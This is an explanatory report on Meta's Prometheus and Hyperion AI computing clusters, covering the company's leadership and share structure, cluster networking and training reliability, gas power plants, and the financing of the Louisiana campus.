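# Mark Zuckerberg and the leadership of Meta's Prometheus and Hyperion AI clusters

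## Who leads Meta's AI data center building

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is building two very large AI computing sites: Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio, and Hyperion in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Mark Zuckerberg, who founded the company in 2004 and remains its chairman and chief executive, announced both by name in July 2025. The sites serve Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), the division that develops Meta's AI models. Since January 2026, a company-wide initiative called Meta Compute has been responsible for planning, financing and building Meta's computing capacity.

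Each site is meant to hold a cluster, a large set of AI chips in one or more buildings, networked so they can work on a single job. Most of the chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), the type developers use to train and run most large AI models.

Training a large language model takes so much computation that it needs thousands of GPUs. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well. A common rule of thumb is that this takes six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took roughly 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion operations, or 3.8 × 10²⁵. Meta used Nvidia H100 GPUs, which each ran at around 400 trillion operations a second in practice,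 so a single chip would have needed some 3,000 years. With the up to 16,384 chips that Meta used, the ideal time is a little over two months.

The chips have to work together. Usually, each group of GPUs holds a copy of the model, processes its own share of the text and calculates how the parameters should change. All the groups then combine their results before any of them takes the next step. A training run repeats this cycle many times, and one dead chip or slow link can hold up thousands of other chips, so the network counts as part of the cluster.

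Companies measure such sites in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts, because the power supply limits how many chips can run at once. One gigawatt used continuously for a year is 8.76 terawatt-hours, about as much electricity as 800,000 American homes use in that time. An H100 GPU needs very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling, so a gigawatt could run around 700,000 of them. Newer GPUs each use more power but also do more computation.

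Nearly all of this is capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and network equipment. Meta expects capital expenditure of at least $135 billion in 2026, according to Gerut (2026) in the Fortune article *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*.

### The announcement of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 Zuckerberg posted on Meta's social networks that the company would invest "hundreds of billions of dollars into compute to build superintelligence". In the industry, "compute" means computing capacity and "superintelligence" means AI that surpasses people at most mental work. He wrote that Prometheus would come online in 2026 and that Hyperion would be able to grow to 5 GW over several years. He added that more "titan clusters" would follow, and that just one would cover an area equal to a significant part of Manhattan.

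Zuckerberg's post is less specific than it sounds. He spoke of several multi-gigawatt clusters, but the closest he came to giving a figure for Prometheus was citing a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Meta was on track to be the first AI lab with a cluster of more than 1 GW. For Hyperion, he gave a maximum capacity but no date for reaching it. The only firm deadline is the end of 2026 for Prometheus to be "online", which could mean its first hall or its last.

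Zuckerberg also used the post to recruit, promising that MSL would have "by far the greatest compute per researcher". AI researchers test ideas by training models, and at most labs they have to wait for the chips to do it. A company can raise compute per researcher by buying more GPUs or by keeping the team small. Zuckerberg planned to do both, and said in the same post that he wanted the most talent-dense team in the industry.

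In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, which was poorly received. Outside developers found it weaker than its published scores had led them to expect. Meta had also entered an experimental version, tuned for conversation, on a popular public leaderboard, and it differed from the version people could download. Meta then postponed Behemoth, the largest model in the family.

Zuckerberg responded in June with a deal in which Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. At the end of that month Zuckerberg told staff that Meta's AI teams would be combined into Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) under Wang, with Nat Friedman, the former head of the software platform GitHub, in charge of AI products. Meta had already begun a hiring drive, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, complained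 that it was offering his staff $100 million signing bonuses. In July Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, formerly of OpenAI, as MSL's chief scientist.

Meta announced the clusters two weeks after founding the labs that would use them, and the announcement makes most sense as part of the same effort. Money could attract researchers, but those who already had good salaries at OpenAI or Google might care more about the clusters' chips.

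### Why Zuckerberg can commit such sums

Unlike most chief executives, Zuckerberg can promise hundreds of billions of dollars for an unproven aim without the risk that shareholders will remove him. Meta's Class A stock trades on Nasdaq and carries one vote a share, while its Class B stock carries ten and makes up most of Zuckerberg's holding. He owns about 13.4% of the company but has 60.6% of the votes, and Gerut notes that this lets him elect the entire board by himself and decide most questions put to shareholders.

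Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), an October notice to shareholders, lists 315.8 million Class B shares owned by holding entities tied to Zuckerberg. At ten votes per share, these entities have about 3.16 billion votes, or 56.1% of the total, which is a majority even without the rest of his stock.

Some investors object to Meta's share structure. In 2026 the pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management, a small investment firm, proposed that Meta move to one vote per share within about seven years. It argued that the present structure had allowed governance failures and costly penalties. The board opposed the proposal, according to Boardroom Alpha, a service that tracks company filings. Zuckerberg can defeat any such proposal alone, so the board's position made little difference.

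Zuckerberg can speak openly about the risk of misspending on AI, while most heads of public companies could not expect to keep their jobs if they did the same. On the podcast *Access* in September 2025, he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he thought the risk of moving too slowly was greater.

In his July 2025 post, Zuckerberg wrote, "We have the capital from our business to do this." But by late 2025, Gerut reports, Meta had decided that it needed to raise money from outside, which brought the building programme into conflict with his control. Whenever Meta issues Class A shares, to pay staff or to raise cash, his share of the votes shrinks. For years the company offset this by buying back its own stock, and his voting power rose from 53.7% in 2013 to the present 60.6%. But buybacks use cash that Meta now wants for AI. It bought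 back $26.3 billion of stock in 2025 and then none for four quarters in a row, while it continued to pay employees in shares.

Meta's solution was to create a third class of stock with no votes. Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator in October, sets out the terms. Shareholders would receive one new Class C share for each share they held, under a charter that takes effect on 19 January 2027. Meta could then sell more Class C shares to investors, pay employees with them or use them for acquisitions without changing anyone's voting power. The board approved the plan on 19 October. Zuckerberg's holding entities gave their written consent the next day, and Meta told its other shareholders that no further vote was necessary.

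Zuckerberg would get Class C shares on the same one-for-one basis, with limits on selling them. He could sell a fifth of them at once. Meta calls the remaining 80% "stapled", meaning that for each one he sells, he must also sell a voting share or convert a ten-vote share into a one-vote share. At first, he generally couldn't cash in most of his new stock without giving up votes, which Meta presents as a guarantee. But every quarter in which he works full-time as an executive or as executive chairman would free another 2.5% of the original allotment from this rule, so after 32 quarters, or eight years, he could sell all of his Class C shares and keep his votes.

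Meta does not appear to have needed the new share class to pay for its AI plans, at least for some years. Gerut found in a Meta filing that the company could have raised about $700 billion in ordinary equity before Zuckerberg lost his majority. By simple arithmetic, Meta would have to issue around 1.2 billion new Class A shares, nearly half its current total share count, to reduce him to half the votes.

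The sale Meta planned was far smaller, at $97.5 billion, according to 金融界's *Meta因股东诉讼暂缓发行无投票权C类股 原计划集资975亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news item that draws on reporting by The Information. Meta's market value was about $1.7 trillion in November, according to 钛媒体's *Meta基础设施主管与工程联席主管将于2027年离职*. At that price, selling $97.5 billion of ordinary Class A stock would have cut Zuckerberg's share of the votes from 60.6% to about 59%. He also had personal reasons to want shares he could sell without losing votes, including his pledges to his philanthropic organisation and a wealth tax then before California's voters.

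Shareholders sued within days. *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) quotes their charge that Zuckerberg "has always been fixated with his control". The plaintiffs include union pension funds, and Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg* describes a proposed class action against him and Meta's directors in Delaware's Court of Chancery. According to 金融界's summary of the complaint, the plaintiffs argue that Zuckerberg could sell about $23.8 billion of stock at once and stay in control, that ordinary shareholders would gain no influence in return, and that the committee of independent directors never properly examined the plan. Meta's spokesperson replied that the new shares give the company another way to raise money and more flexibility as AI drives the business.

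The charge against the committee looks like the weakest of these. Its members held talks with Zuckerberg for months and at one point discussed resigning if they could not reach an agreement, which suggests they did not simply approve what he wanted. But one of the three, DoorDash chief executive Tony Xu, had disclosed a personal friendship with Zuckerberg, and the plaintiffs will presumably cite it.

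Meta backed down in November and suspended the issue of Class C shares while the lawsuits continue, according to *Meta setzt die Ausgabe der C-Aktien während der Klagen aus* (Dobler, 2026). The sale planned for January is therefore off, and the trial is due in April 2027. Meta can still borrow or sell Class A shares in the meantime, and Zuckerberg's control of the company will be the same whichever way the court rules. The case will decide whether Meta can keep selling stock for years without reducing that control.

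### Meta Compute and the people who run it

Zuckerberg set up Meta Compute on 12 January 2026 and called it a top-level initiative. He wrote that Meta planned to build tens of gigawatts this decade and hundreds of gigawatts or more over time. Even the low end of that plan is several times Hyperion's 5 GW. He put Santosh Janardhan and Daniel Gross in charge and said they would work closely with Dina Powell McCormick.

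Janardhan was responsible for the engineering, which covered technical architecture, Meta's own chips, the software that runs on them, and the construction and operation of data centers and networks around the world. He already ran most of this as head of infrastructure and co-head of engineering, having joined Facebook in 2009. He also explained the company's work in public. After an outage in October 2021 took all of Meta's services offline for about six hours, the company's engineering blog published a technical account under his name. In May 2023, two years before anyone at Meta spoke of Prometheus, he used the same blog to present the company's first in-house AI chip and a new data center design with room for liquid-cooled AI hardware.

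Gross took on the long-term questions of how much capacity Meta will need years ahead, which suppliers to commit to, and how the economics work out. Apple bought his first company, a search start-up, in 2013, and he later worked on machine learning there. In 2023 he and Nat Friedman bought a cluster of about 2,500 H100s, called Andromeda, for the start-ups they had invested in, when young companies could hardly get GPUs at any price. The next year he co-founded Safe Superintelligence with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and was its chief executive until he left for Meta in the summer of 2025. Andromeda is tiny next to anything Meta builds, but it gave him direct experience of buying scarce chips ahead of demand, which is a good part of his present job.

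Zuckerberg wrote that Powell McCormick would work with governments and sovereign investors to build, deploy, invest in and finance Meta's infrastructure. She was a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration and spent 16 years at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, where she led its business with sovereign clients. She joined Meta's board in April 2025, resigned from it with immediate effect on 19 December, according to Boardroom Alpha, and returned in January as president and vice chairman. Boardroom Alpha lists a salary of $1 million, a signing payment of $2 million, a stock grant of $60 million and a bonus target of twice her salary. Companies rarely choose a president whose main work is raising capital and dealing with states, but the choice makes sense for Meta, which needs land, permits, power plants and outside investors all at once.

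This arrangement lasted ten months. *Meta's Indian American infrastructure chief Santosh Janardhan to step down* (Quasim, 2026) reports that Janardhan told colleagues on 11 November 2026 that he would leave early in 2027, after 17 years. He set out the handover in an internal memo. According to EconoTimes' *Janardhan to Support Meta's Infrastructure Handover Through Q1 2027* (2026), he will stay until the end of March, and Dave Brown will take over the infrastructure work within Meta Compute.

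Brown had been at Meta only since July, as a vice president of infrastructure. Before that he spent nearly 20 years at Amazon, where he rose to run the computing services of Amazon Web Services, its cloud business, including the service that rents servers by the hour. He knows how to run very large fleets of machines, but his new job has more to do with concrete, substations and contractors than his old one did. He is also taking over in the middle of construction, with Hyperion years from its full size. The months of overlap with Janardhan should help, but whether they are enough will depend a good deal on the managers below both men, about whom Meta says little.

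It is less clear who now leads Meta Compute as a whole. In January the leaders were Janardhan and Gross, with Powell McCormick as a partner. Later press reports name Powell McCormick and Gross, which would mean that she moved from working alongside the initiative to running it. Zuckerberg did not hint at such a plan in his January post, and it is unclear whether the change came with Janardhan's resignation or before it. 钛媒体's report on his departure says he became co-head in January but does not mention him giving up the role. Brown's title covers only infrastructure. If the later reports are right, a financier and an investor lead Meta Compute, and the chief engineer is a level below them.

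### How the labs and the builders connect

Formally, MSL trains the models and Meta Compute supplies the machines. In October 2026, Zuckerberg called one of the resulting models, Muse Wonder, "our first frontier model" in Meta's quarterly results (Meta, 2026).

In practice, MSL is one of several users of Meta's computing capacity. The systems that select content and ads for Facebook and Instagram also run on GPUs, and they bring in nearly all of Meta's revenue. Gross's group has to combine these demands and order chips and power years before anyone knows what future models will need. He is well placed to judge MSL's share because he came to Meta as part of the hiring drive for MSL.

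Meta has not published how it divides the finished capacity. When Wang's researchers and the advertising engineers want the same GPUs in the same month, Meta has to choose between a better model next year and more revenue this quarter, and no public document names who decides. Zuckerberg is the only executive known to oversee the labs, the advertising business and Meta Compute, so he probably decides the hard cases. His promise of the most compute per researcher is difficult to check because Meta discloses neither MSL's headcount nor its share of the chips.

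## Prometheus, the cluster in New Albany, Ohio

Prometheus stretches along the New Albany Business Park, just outside Columbus, Ohio. Meta broke ground on its first data center there in 2017, and in 2024 the site was still running ordinary web traffic. *Inside Prometheus* (2026), a post on Meta's engineering blog by Lee, Bayani and colleagues, reports that by October 2026 the site held hundreds of thousands of GPUs that could work together. Meta had finished the first phase and trained its Muse models on it. Meta plans to expand the cluster to about one million GPUs.

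### Halls, tents and rented space

Meta got this far in two years by putting GPUs in almost any building it could fill. Some are in conventional halls, some in newer buildings that Meta designed for AI, and others in lightweight rapid deployment structures, which the press usually calls tents. Miles of fiber connect the buildings. *Meta Prometheus*, a profile by the research group Epoch AI based on satellite images and permits, lists 27 buildings, some unfinished. Eighteen are tents, and at least four belong to QTS and Vantage, which lease out data center space.

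Halls built for web servers are poorly suited to modern AI chips, because a rack of these chips needs far more power and cooling. Meta adapted with a rack design called Catalina. *Meta's GB200 cluster* (Lockwood, 2026) describes 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200-generation GPUs on Catalina racks, in five Meta buildings of 30 megawatts (MW) each. Liquid cools the chips, but many older halls can only cool air. Lockwood notes that each pair of chip racks therefore comes with four racks of heat exchangers, which pass the heat from the liquid into the room. This lets Meta use buildings it already has, although two thirds of the racks in such a hall contain no GPUs.

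*Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers* (Morales, 2026) reports that a tent takes about three months to put up. By comparison, Epoch AI dates the land clearing for the first two permanent buildings to April 2022 and estimates that one of them was running by October 2025, though Meta may not have been building continuously.

Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy and data center projects, reports in *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* that Zuckerberg dropped a design Meta had refined over a decade and told his team to put tens of thousands of chips in tents. He told The Information in July 2025 that the reason was speed. The price of the chips helps explain the hurry. If each costs $60,000, as Cleanview estimates, and stays useful for five years, Meta loses about $100 million for every month that 100,000 of them sit idle for lack of a building.

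In return, Meta gives up protection against failure. A normal data center has backup generators and spare cooling, because users notice at once when a website goes down. SemiAnalysis pointed out in July 2025 that Meta's tents had no diesel backup, and it expected Meta to shut down some work on the hottest days. Such interruptions are more tolerable in training than in running a service like Instagram, because a training job can restart from its last saved state.

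### How separate buildings work as one machine

GPUs that are close together can exchange much more data than GPUs in different buildings, so engineers build the cluster in layers and try to keep the heaviest traffic within the smallest layer.

The smallest unit is 72 GPUs in two neighbouring Catalina racks. NVLink, a very fast network, connects them so that software can treat them as one large chip. NVIDIA's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age* gives a total bandwidth of 130 terabytes a second for a newer version of this unit, or about 7,200 gigabits a second per GPU in each direction. Engineers can split a single multiplication across these GPUs, even though each one must wait for the others' partial results before it can continue.

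Each GPU has 800 gigabits a second for traffic outside its unit, a ninth of what it has inside. Meta uses two kinds of network at this level. In its scheduled fabric, the switches spread data evenly over all the links, and a sender transmits only when the receiver has room. According to the trade publication Converge Digest, this helps with AI training, which typically produces a few enormous flows that can jam one link while others stand idle. In the non-scheduled fabric, senders transmit without this check, and the switches are simpler and can queue little data.

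Backend aggregation is a layer of large switches above both that connects the networks of different buildings and regions. Meta uses "region" to mean a group of data centers in one area. It puts the capacity between a pair of regions at 16 to 48 petabits a second. A petabit is a million gigabits, so 20,000 to 60,000 GPUs could send data between the regions at once, each at its full 800 gigabits a second.

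Prometheus has far more GPUs than that, and Meta deliberately oversubscribes the links, connecting more GPUs than they could serve if all sent data at full speed. The oversubscription ratio between a building's network and the aggregation layer is typically about 4.5 to 1. If every GPU sent data to another building at once, each would get around 180 gigabits a second, a fortieth of its speed within its own unit.

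This is workable for training if little of the traffic has to leave the building. The GPUs in one building usually add up their proposed changes to the model first, then exchange a single combined set with the other buildings. A job that sent data freely across the whole site would spend much of its time waiting.

When a switch fills up, the signal takes time to travel back along a long cable to the sender, and by then more data is already on the way. Meta therefore uses switches with large memories on the long routes to hold this data instead of dropping it. Meta also has to choose how to wire the regions together. Connecting each switch to one counterpart is simpler to manage, but spreading its links over several counterparts limits the damage when one fails.

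### Training Muse Wonder

Muse Wonder is the best evidence that the cluster works, since Meta trained it on the first phase. Lee and colleagues describe the model as state of the art on "personal and professional agentic tasks", meaning multi-step jobs that a model carries out for a user. This is Meta's own assessment and covers only one kind of work, so it does not establish that Muse Wonder is as good overall as the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

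The engineers' reliability figures are more useful. They report that goodput, the share of a run's time spent on useful progress, was more than 85% in pre-training, when the model learns from a huge body of data. It was over 90% in reinforcement learning, when the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes. The difference may arise because GPUs spend much of reinforcement learning generating answers separately, so one fault holds up fewer of them.

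During these runs, Lee and colleagues counted about one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours. Firmware fixes and other changes have since raised the figure to more than 54,000. At the earlier rate, a single GPU would run for over five years on average before an interruption. But if any fault stops the whole job, a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 28 minutes on average, and a job on a million GPUs would be interrupted in under three minutes. At the newer rate, the intervals are 32 minutes and just over three minutes. These job sizes are examples, not the number of GPUs that trained Muse Wonder.

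Goodput of 85% on the 100,000-GPU job would leave about four minutes after each interruption to find the fault, replace the machine, reload the model and redo any lost work. The same goodput on a million GPUs would leave 25 seconds for those steps.

Engineers limit the lost work by saving the job's state at intervals, but each save also takes time. A standard approximation for the best interval is √(2 × the time a save takes × the average time between interruptions). If each save stops the job for 10 seconds and interruptions come every 28 minutes, the best interval is about three minutes, and saving and redoing work take up about 11% of the time. If interruptions come every three minutes, that share rises to about a third, not counting the time spent restarting.

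In the largest clusters, engineers have to keep most of the job going when something breaks. They can store saved states in the memory of other machines, which is faster than writing them to disk, and keep spare servers ready. According to Google Cloud's *A developer's guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale*, companies can end up buying 10–20% more hardware than they need as a buffer. Engineers can also let the remaining groups of GPUs, each with its own copy of the model, continue without the failed group until it is repaired.

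Meta's chips do not seem to fail less often than before. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 GPUs, the job had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, or one per 50,000 GPU-hours. This is a slightly lower rate than in the Muse Wonder runs. Lockwood attributes more than half of the interruptions to faulty GPUs and their memory. The job was still up about 90% of the time. If Muse Wonder used many more GPUs, as it probably did, Meta has become much better at recovering from faults but not at preventing them.

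### Gas plants beside the data centers

Prometheus draws some power from the public grid, but Meta is relying on gas plants for most of the tents. The Williams Companies, a natural gas business, builds and runs the plants through a subsidiary, Will-Power OH, and sells the electricity to Sidecat, a Meta affiliate. The plants operate "behind the meter", which here means they supply the data centers directly and have no grid connection.

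Socrates South, the first of the gas-fired plants, has a rated capacity of 200 MW. Ohio's Power Siting Board approved it in June 2025, according to Gas Processing News' *OPSB approves construction of Licking County (U.S.) natural gas-fired power plant* (2025). Its 15 turbines and 15 piston engines can together produce up to 258 MW, according to Cleanview's *Meta New Albany (Socrates)*. With this surplus, a few of them can fail without cutting power to the chips, and batteries add some further protection.

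The plant opened in August 2026, 17 months after the first filing. Data centers can wait six to ten years for electric service by the traditional route, according to Fisher and Abi-Nader (2026) in *Socrates South Shows the Benefits of Consumer-Regulated Electricity*. They credit the faster timeline to a 2025 Ohio law clarifying that fully off-grid plants could skip the queue for a grid connection.

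Its twin, Socrates North, is also rated at 200 MW. The Ohio Power Siting Board approved it on 18 September 2025, and the board's announcement, *OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant* (2025), quotes Governor Mike DeWine in support. Cleanview gave the third quarter of 2026 as the target for both plants, but North missed it. Epoch AI cites drone images from early September that show a full set of turbines, none of them running. The plant was still under construction at the start of October, according to Miller's *Tuesday hearing about a gas-fired power plant in Licking County* (2026).

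This delay used up much of the time Meta had saved with the tents. Five of the twelve tents on the northern site had roofs by January 2026. At the end of August all twelve looked finished but were waiting for power. Half of them depend on Socrates North. The other half will probably need a third plant, Socrates the Younger, which Epoch AI expects in the third quarter of 2028. Knox Pages' *OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant* (2026) gives the plant's capacity as 250 MW, with 116 MW of batteries, and reports that the board attached 36 conditions to its approval in June.

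Will-Power also wants to build a 500 MW plant called NEO, which was still at the pre-application stage in June, according to Farm and Dairy's *Ohio Power Siting Board approves fifth natural gas power plant*. The board scheduled a public hearing for 6 October. Two days before the hearing, the Columbus Free Press published *Tell the Ohio Power Siting Board* (Becker, 2026), an appeal against the plant. Becker objects that simple-cycle turbines are the least efficient type, and calculates that NEO could emit nearly 3.5 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, plus 197 tons of fine particles and 243 tons of nitrogen oxides.

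The greenhouse gas figure would be high even for simple-cycle turbines producing 500 MW all year, so it is probably the maximum if all the equipment ran at full capacity. Becker's point about efficiency is still correct, because a larger combined-cycle plant uses the turbines' waste heat to generate more electricity from the same gas, though it takes longer to build.

Residents also object to the number of plants. The Ground Rules' *Data centers and gas power in New Albany, Ohio*, a local campaign site, lists seven, totaling 1,936 MW, some of them for other companies' data centers. Two of the seven still need state approval, and the campaign is urging people to comment on NEO by 20 December.

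Officials have mostly addressed a different concern, that households will end up paying. *Central Ohio Data Center Will Have Its Own Power Plant* (Beasley, 2026) quotes a spokesman for the board on Socrates the Younger: "Taxpayers and ratepayers will not pay any of the costs." That is a good answer for an off-grid plant with a private buyer, but it doesn't help people who live downwind, whose protection depends on the board's conditions and the air permits.

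Concern about electricity bills is more justified where Meta uses the grid. In late 2025, Meta and the utility AEP Ohio asked the state for permission to run four temporary lines from a substation built for Intel, which had slowed work on its chip factories nearby. WYSU (2025) reports that the service would last from 2026 to 2028 and that Meta's payments would cover the full cost of the substation. If so, the payments would recover a stranded investment, though Meta's demand could still raise electricity prices for everyone else.

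Meta has also signed nuclear contracts, but they will not power any idle tents soon. They include 2.1 GW from Vistra's existing plants, which already feed the grid, and a planned 1.2 GW from small reactors by the start-up Oklo. The reactors are planned for a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County (WYSU, 2026), and Cleanview expects them around 2030 at the earliest.

### One gigawatt and one million GPUs

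Zuckerberg's promise that Prometheus would come online in 2026 was easy to keep because its first buildings were already running in 2025, but reaching a gigawatt was harder. Epoch AI estimates IT power, the power available to computing equipment. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts total power, including cooling and other needs, at about 1.3 times IT power. The table multiplies Epoch AI's estimates by that factor. Rows after August 2026 are projections.

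| Date | IT power (MW) | Whole site, at 1.3 times (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 76 | 99 |
| January 2026 | 368 | 478 |
| August 2026 | 471 | 612 |
| November 2026 | 676 | 879 |
| January 2027 | 740 | 962 |
| April 2027 | 804 | 1,045 |
| July 2028 | 1,022 | 1,329 |

On these figures, Prometheus will almost certainly end 2026 below 1 GW of IT power, and probably below 1 GW in total. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* puts the power needed beyond IT at an extra 20–50%, and only the very top of that range would lift the November projection past 1 GW. Epoch AI had earlier expected the whole site to pass 1 GW in May 2026, so it now looks about a year behind that forecast. Meta's engineers call the cluster "gigawatt-scale", which describes the plan better than the site at the time they wrote. Zuckerberg had hoped Meta would be the first to reach a gigawatt, but Cleanview doubts that it was.

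With the hardware that Lockwood describes, 1 GW cannot power a million GPUs. A Catalina rack uses 94 kilowatts for 36 GPUs, or 2.6 kilowatts each, so a million would need 2.6 GW before cooling. The 83,000-GPU cluster uses less, about 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, probably because the racks rarely all draw their maximum at once. At that rate, 1 GW would power about 550,000 GPUs, close to the 500,000 that Blocks and Files' *Meta superintelligence push to drive huge demand for storage* gave for the site in 2025.

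By the same arithmetic, the 471 MW that Epoch AI estimated for August could run between 180,000 and 260,000 GPUs at 1.8 to 2.6 kilowatts each. That only just fits Meta's claim of "hundreds of thousands" at present.

Meta may intend Prometheus to grow well past 1 GW. Its three approved gas plants and NEO would together supply 1,150 MW in addition to grid power. But NEO would add perhaps 385 MW of IT power to Epoch AI's projection for 2028, and the total would still support fewer than 800,000 GB200 GPUs. To reach a million, Meta would need either more power than it has so far arranged in New Albany or chips that use less power, though each new generation has tended to use more.

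## Hyperion, the cluster in Richland Parish, Louisiana

Hyperion is one enormous campus that Meta is building at Holly Ridge, in rural northeast Louisiana, whereas Prometheus is spread across several buildings in Ohio. The local utility, Entergy Louisiana, wants to supply Hyperion from ten large gas plants on the public grid. This is slower than using private plants, and it affects Entergy's other customers, more than a million of them, because they share the grid and some of its costs.

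### From $10 billion to more than $50 billion

Meta announced the campus in December 2024 as a $10 billion project with more than 4 million square feet of floor space, according to Fortune (2026). By October 2025 the figure was $27 billion. In July 2026 Meta raised it to more than $50 billion, for nearly 10 million square feet and 5 GW of IT capacity, according to *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* from Louisiana Economic Development, the state's business agency. Tom's Hardware's *Meta expands colossal Hyperion AI supercluster plans to 5GW* puts the earlier plan at 2 GW. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, presented the expansion with Governor Jeff Landry.

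The $27 billion covers the buildings and their long-lived power, cooling and network infrastructure, according to Meta (2025), but not the servers. That is $13.5 billion per gigawatt for the 2 GW plan. The newer figure is only about $10 billion per gigawatt, so it almost certainly excludes the servers too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data center costs $50–60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. At that price, 5 GW would cost $250–300 billion, which is why some estimates for Hyperion exceed $250 billion.

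Meta has also quietly added 1,400 acres to its original 2,250, Fortune (2026) reports. The total is about a quarter of the area of Manhattan, so Zuckerberg's comparison in July 2025 was fair for the land, but not for the buildings, which cover 10 million square feet, or about 230 acres.

Hyperion was still under construction when Meta announced the expansion, and Entergy was still building the first gas plants in November 2026. Meta originally expected construction to last until 2030, but press reports now give 2036 for the full site. Zuckerberg had said Hyperion would be able to reach 5 GW over "several years", but completion in 2036 would mean eleven years, longer than that phrase suggests.

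The electricity plan is faster. Burgess (2026), an energy consultant who testified for two groups critical of the project, reports that demand from the expansion should reach its full contracted level in September 2031. This schedule is probably the better guide to what Meta wants, because the company has agreed to minimum payments for the power plants that would meet this demand. Meta may not be able to fill the buildings with chips by then, however.

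### The joint venture with Blue Owl

In October 2025 Meta moved the campus into a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an American investment firm. Meta contributed land and half-finished buildings, and the funds contributed about $7 billion in cash. The venture then paid Meta about $3 billion. The funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%, and they must pay for the $27 billion in the same proportions, roughly $21.6 billion from the funds and $5.4 billion from Meta.

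Blue Owl's funds raised part of their share by selling debt to the bond investor PIMCO and others. Milbank (2025), the law firm that advised the bank arranging the sale, describes the funds as the issuer, so Meta is not the borrower. Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025) puts the whole private capital deal at $30 billion.

Meta manages the construction and the property, and will rent all of the buildings once they are finished. Its initial leases last four years, with options to extend. Investors would not normally finance such a specialized campus on a four-year lease alone, so Meta also guaranteed part of the campus's value for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta may have to pay the difference, up to a cap. For example, if the agreed amount were $20 billion and the campus were worth $12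 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion, unless the cap was lower.

The debt stays largely off Meta's balance sheet because Meta does not count the venture as a company it controls. Under American accounting rules, Meta will record the rent for the years it is reasonably certain to stay, which may be just the first four. It has to record only the part of the guarantee it will probably have to pay.

Critics, including Jonathan Weil of The Wall Street Journal, doubt these assumptions. Meta is the developer, the manager and the only tenant, yet it says it lacks control. It also treats a stay beyond four years as uncertain and a payment under the guarantee as improbable, although leaving would trigger the payment. Meta says in its filings that it does not direct the activities that matter most to the venture's economic results. It has also defended the short leases, saying they give it flexibility,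 and its finance chief, Susan Li, called the partnership "a bold step forward".

Meta's accounting may well comply with the rules, but the guarantee leaves it with much of an owner's risk. Meta may account for the expansion differently, since Burgess describes Evest, the company that will buy the additional electricity, as a wholly owned Meta subsidiary.

The four-year leases also worry Entergy's customers, because Meta's first electricity contract runs for 15 years. The Alliance for Affordable Energy, a Louisiana consumer group, and the Union of Concerned Scientists asked the state regulator to investigate the financing, according to the Alliance's *February's LPSC meeting agenda* (2026).

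### Three gas plants, then seven more

On 30 October 2024, before Meta announced the project, Entergy applied to build the first three plants. Larry Hand, Entergy's vice president of regulatory and public affairs, later said Meta had been looking at the South but not at Louisiana until Entergy approached the company. His account is in a transcript from the Louisiana Public Service Commission (2025), the elected five-member body that regulates the state's utilities.

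The three plants have a combined capacity of 2,262 MW and an estimated cost of $3.2 billion, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). Two of them are at Franklin Farms, beside the campus. The Louisiana Public Service Commission approved all three on 20 August 2025 by four votes to one, with Davante Lewis against, according to its *Minutes from August 20, 2025 Open Session* (2025). It did so through a settlement between Entergy, the commission's staff, Walmart, the Sierra Club and a renewable energy association. The settlement lets the commission disallow imprudent construction costs and requires Entergy to report delays, overruns and Meta's power use. The commission expressly did not approve Entergy's contract with Meta, but it can review the contract later.

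Entergy skipped the competitive bidding that the commission normally requires. Hand said bidding would have added a year. Instead, Entergy took prices for the main equipment from its Texas sister company's tender, which had drawn three bidders. Those prices were fixed, but the costs of labor, concrete and steel were not. *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that one of the plants was over its original budget by November 2026.

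On 25 March 2026 Entergy asked to build seven more plants for Evest, along with batteries and transmission lines. The table uses the capacities, target dates and costs that Burgess compiled from Entergy's testimony.

| Project | Size | Target date | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richland gas units 1 and 2 | 1,508 MW | March 2030 | $3.49 billion |
| Richland gas units 3 and 4 | 1,508 MW | October 2030 | $3.62 billion |
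| Pointe Coupee gas units 1 to 3 | 2,262 MW | December 2030 to June 2031 | $5.80 billion |
| Two batteries beside solar farms | 400 MW | October and December 2028 | $0.73 billion |
| Separate battery | 360 MW | Not set | Not stated |
| Line to St. Landry and switching station | About 150 miles | December 2031 | $1.46 billion |
| Line to El Dorado | About 90 miles | December 2030 | Meta pays |

The seven plants would cost $12.9 billion, or about $2,450 per kilowatt of capacity. The first three were expected to cost around $1,400 per kilowatt. Utilities across the country are competing for the same turbines and builders, which has raised the price of Meta's second phase.

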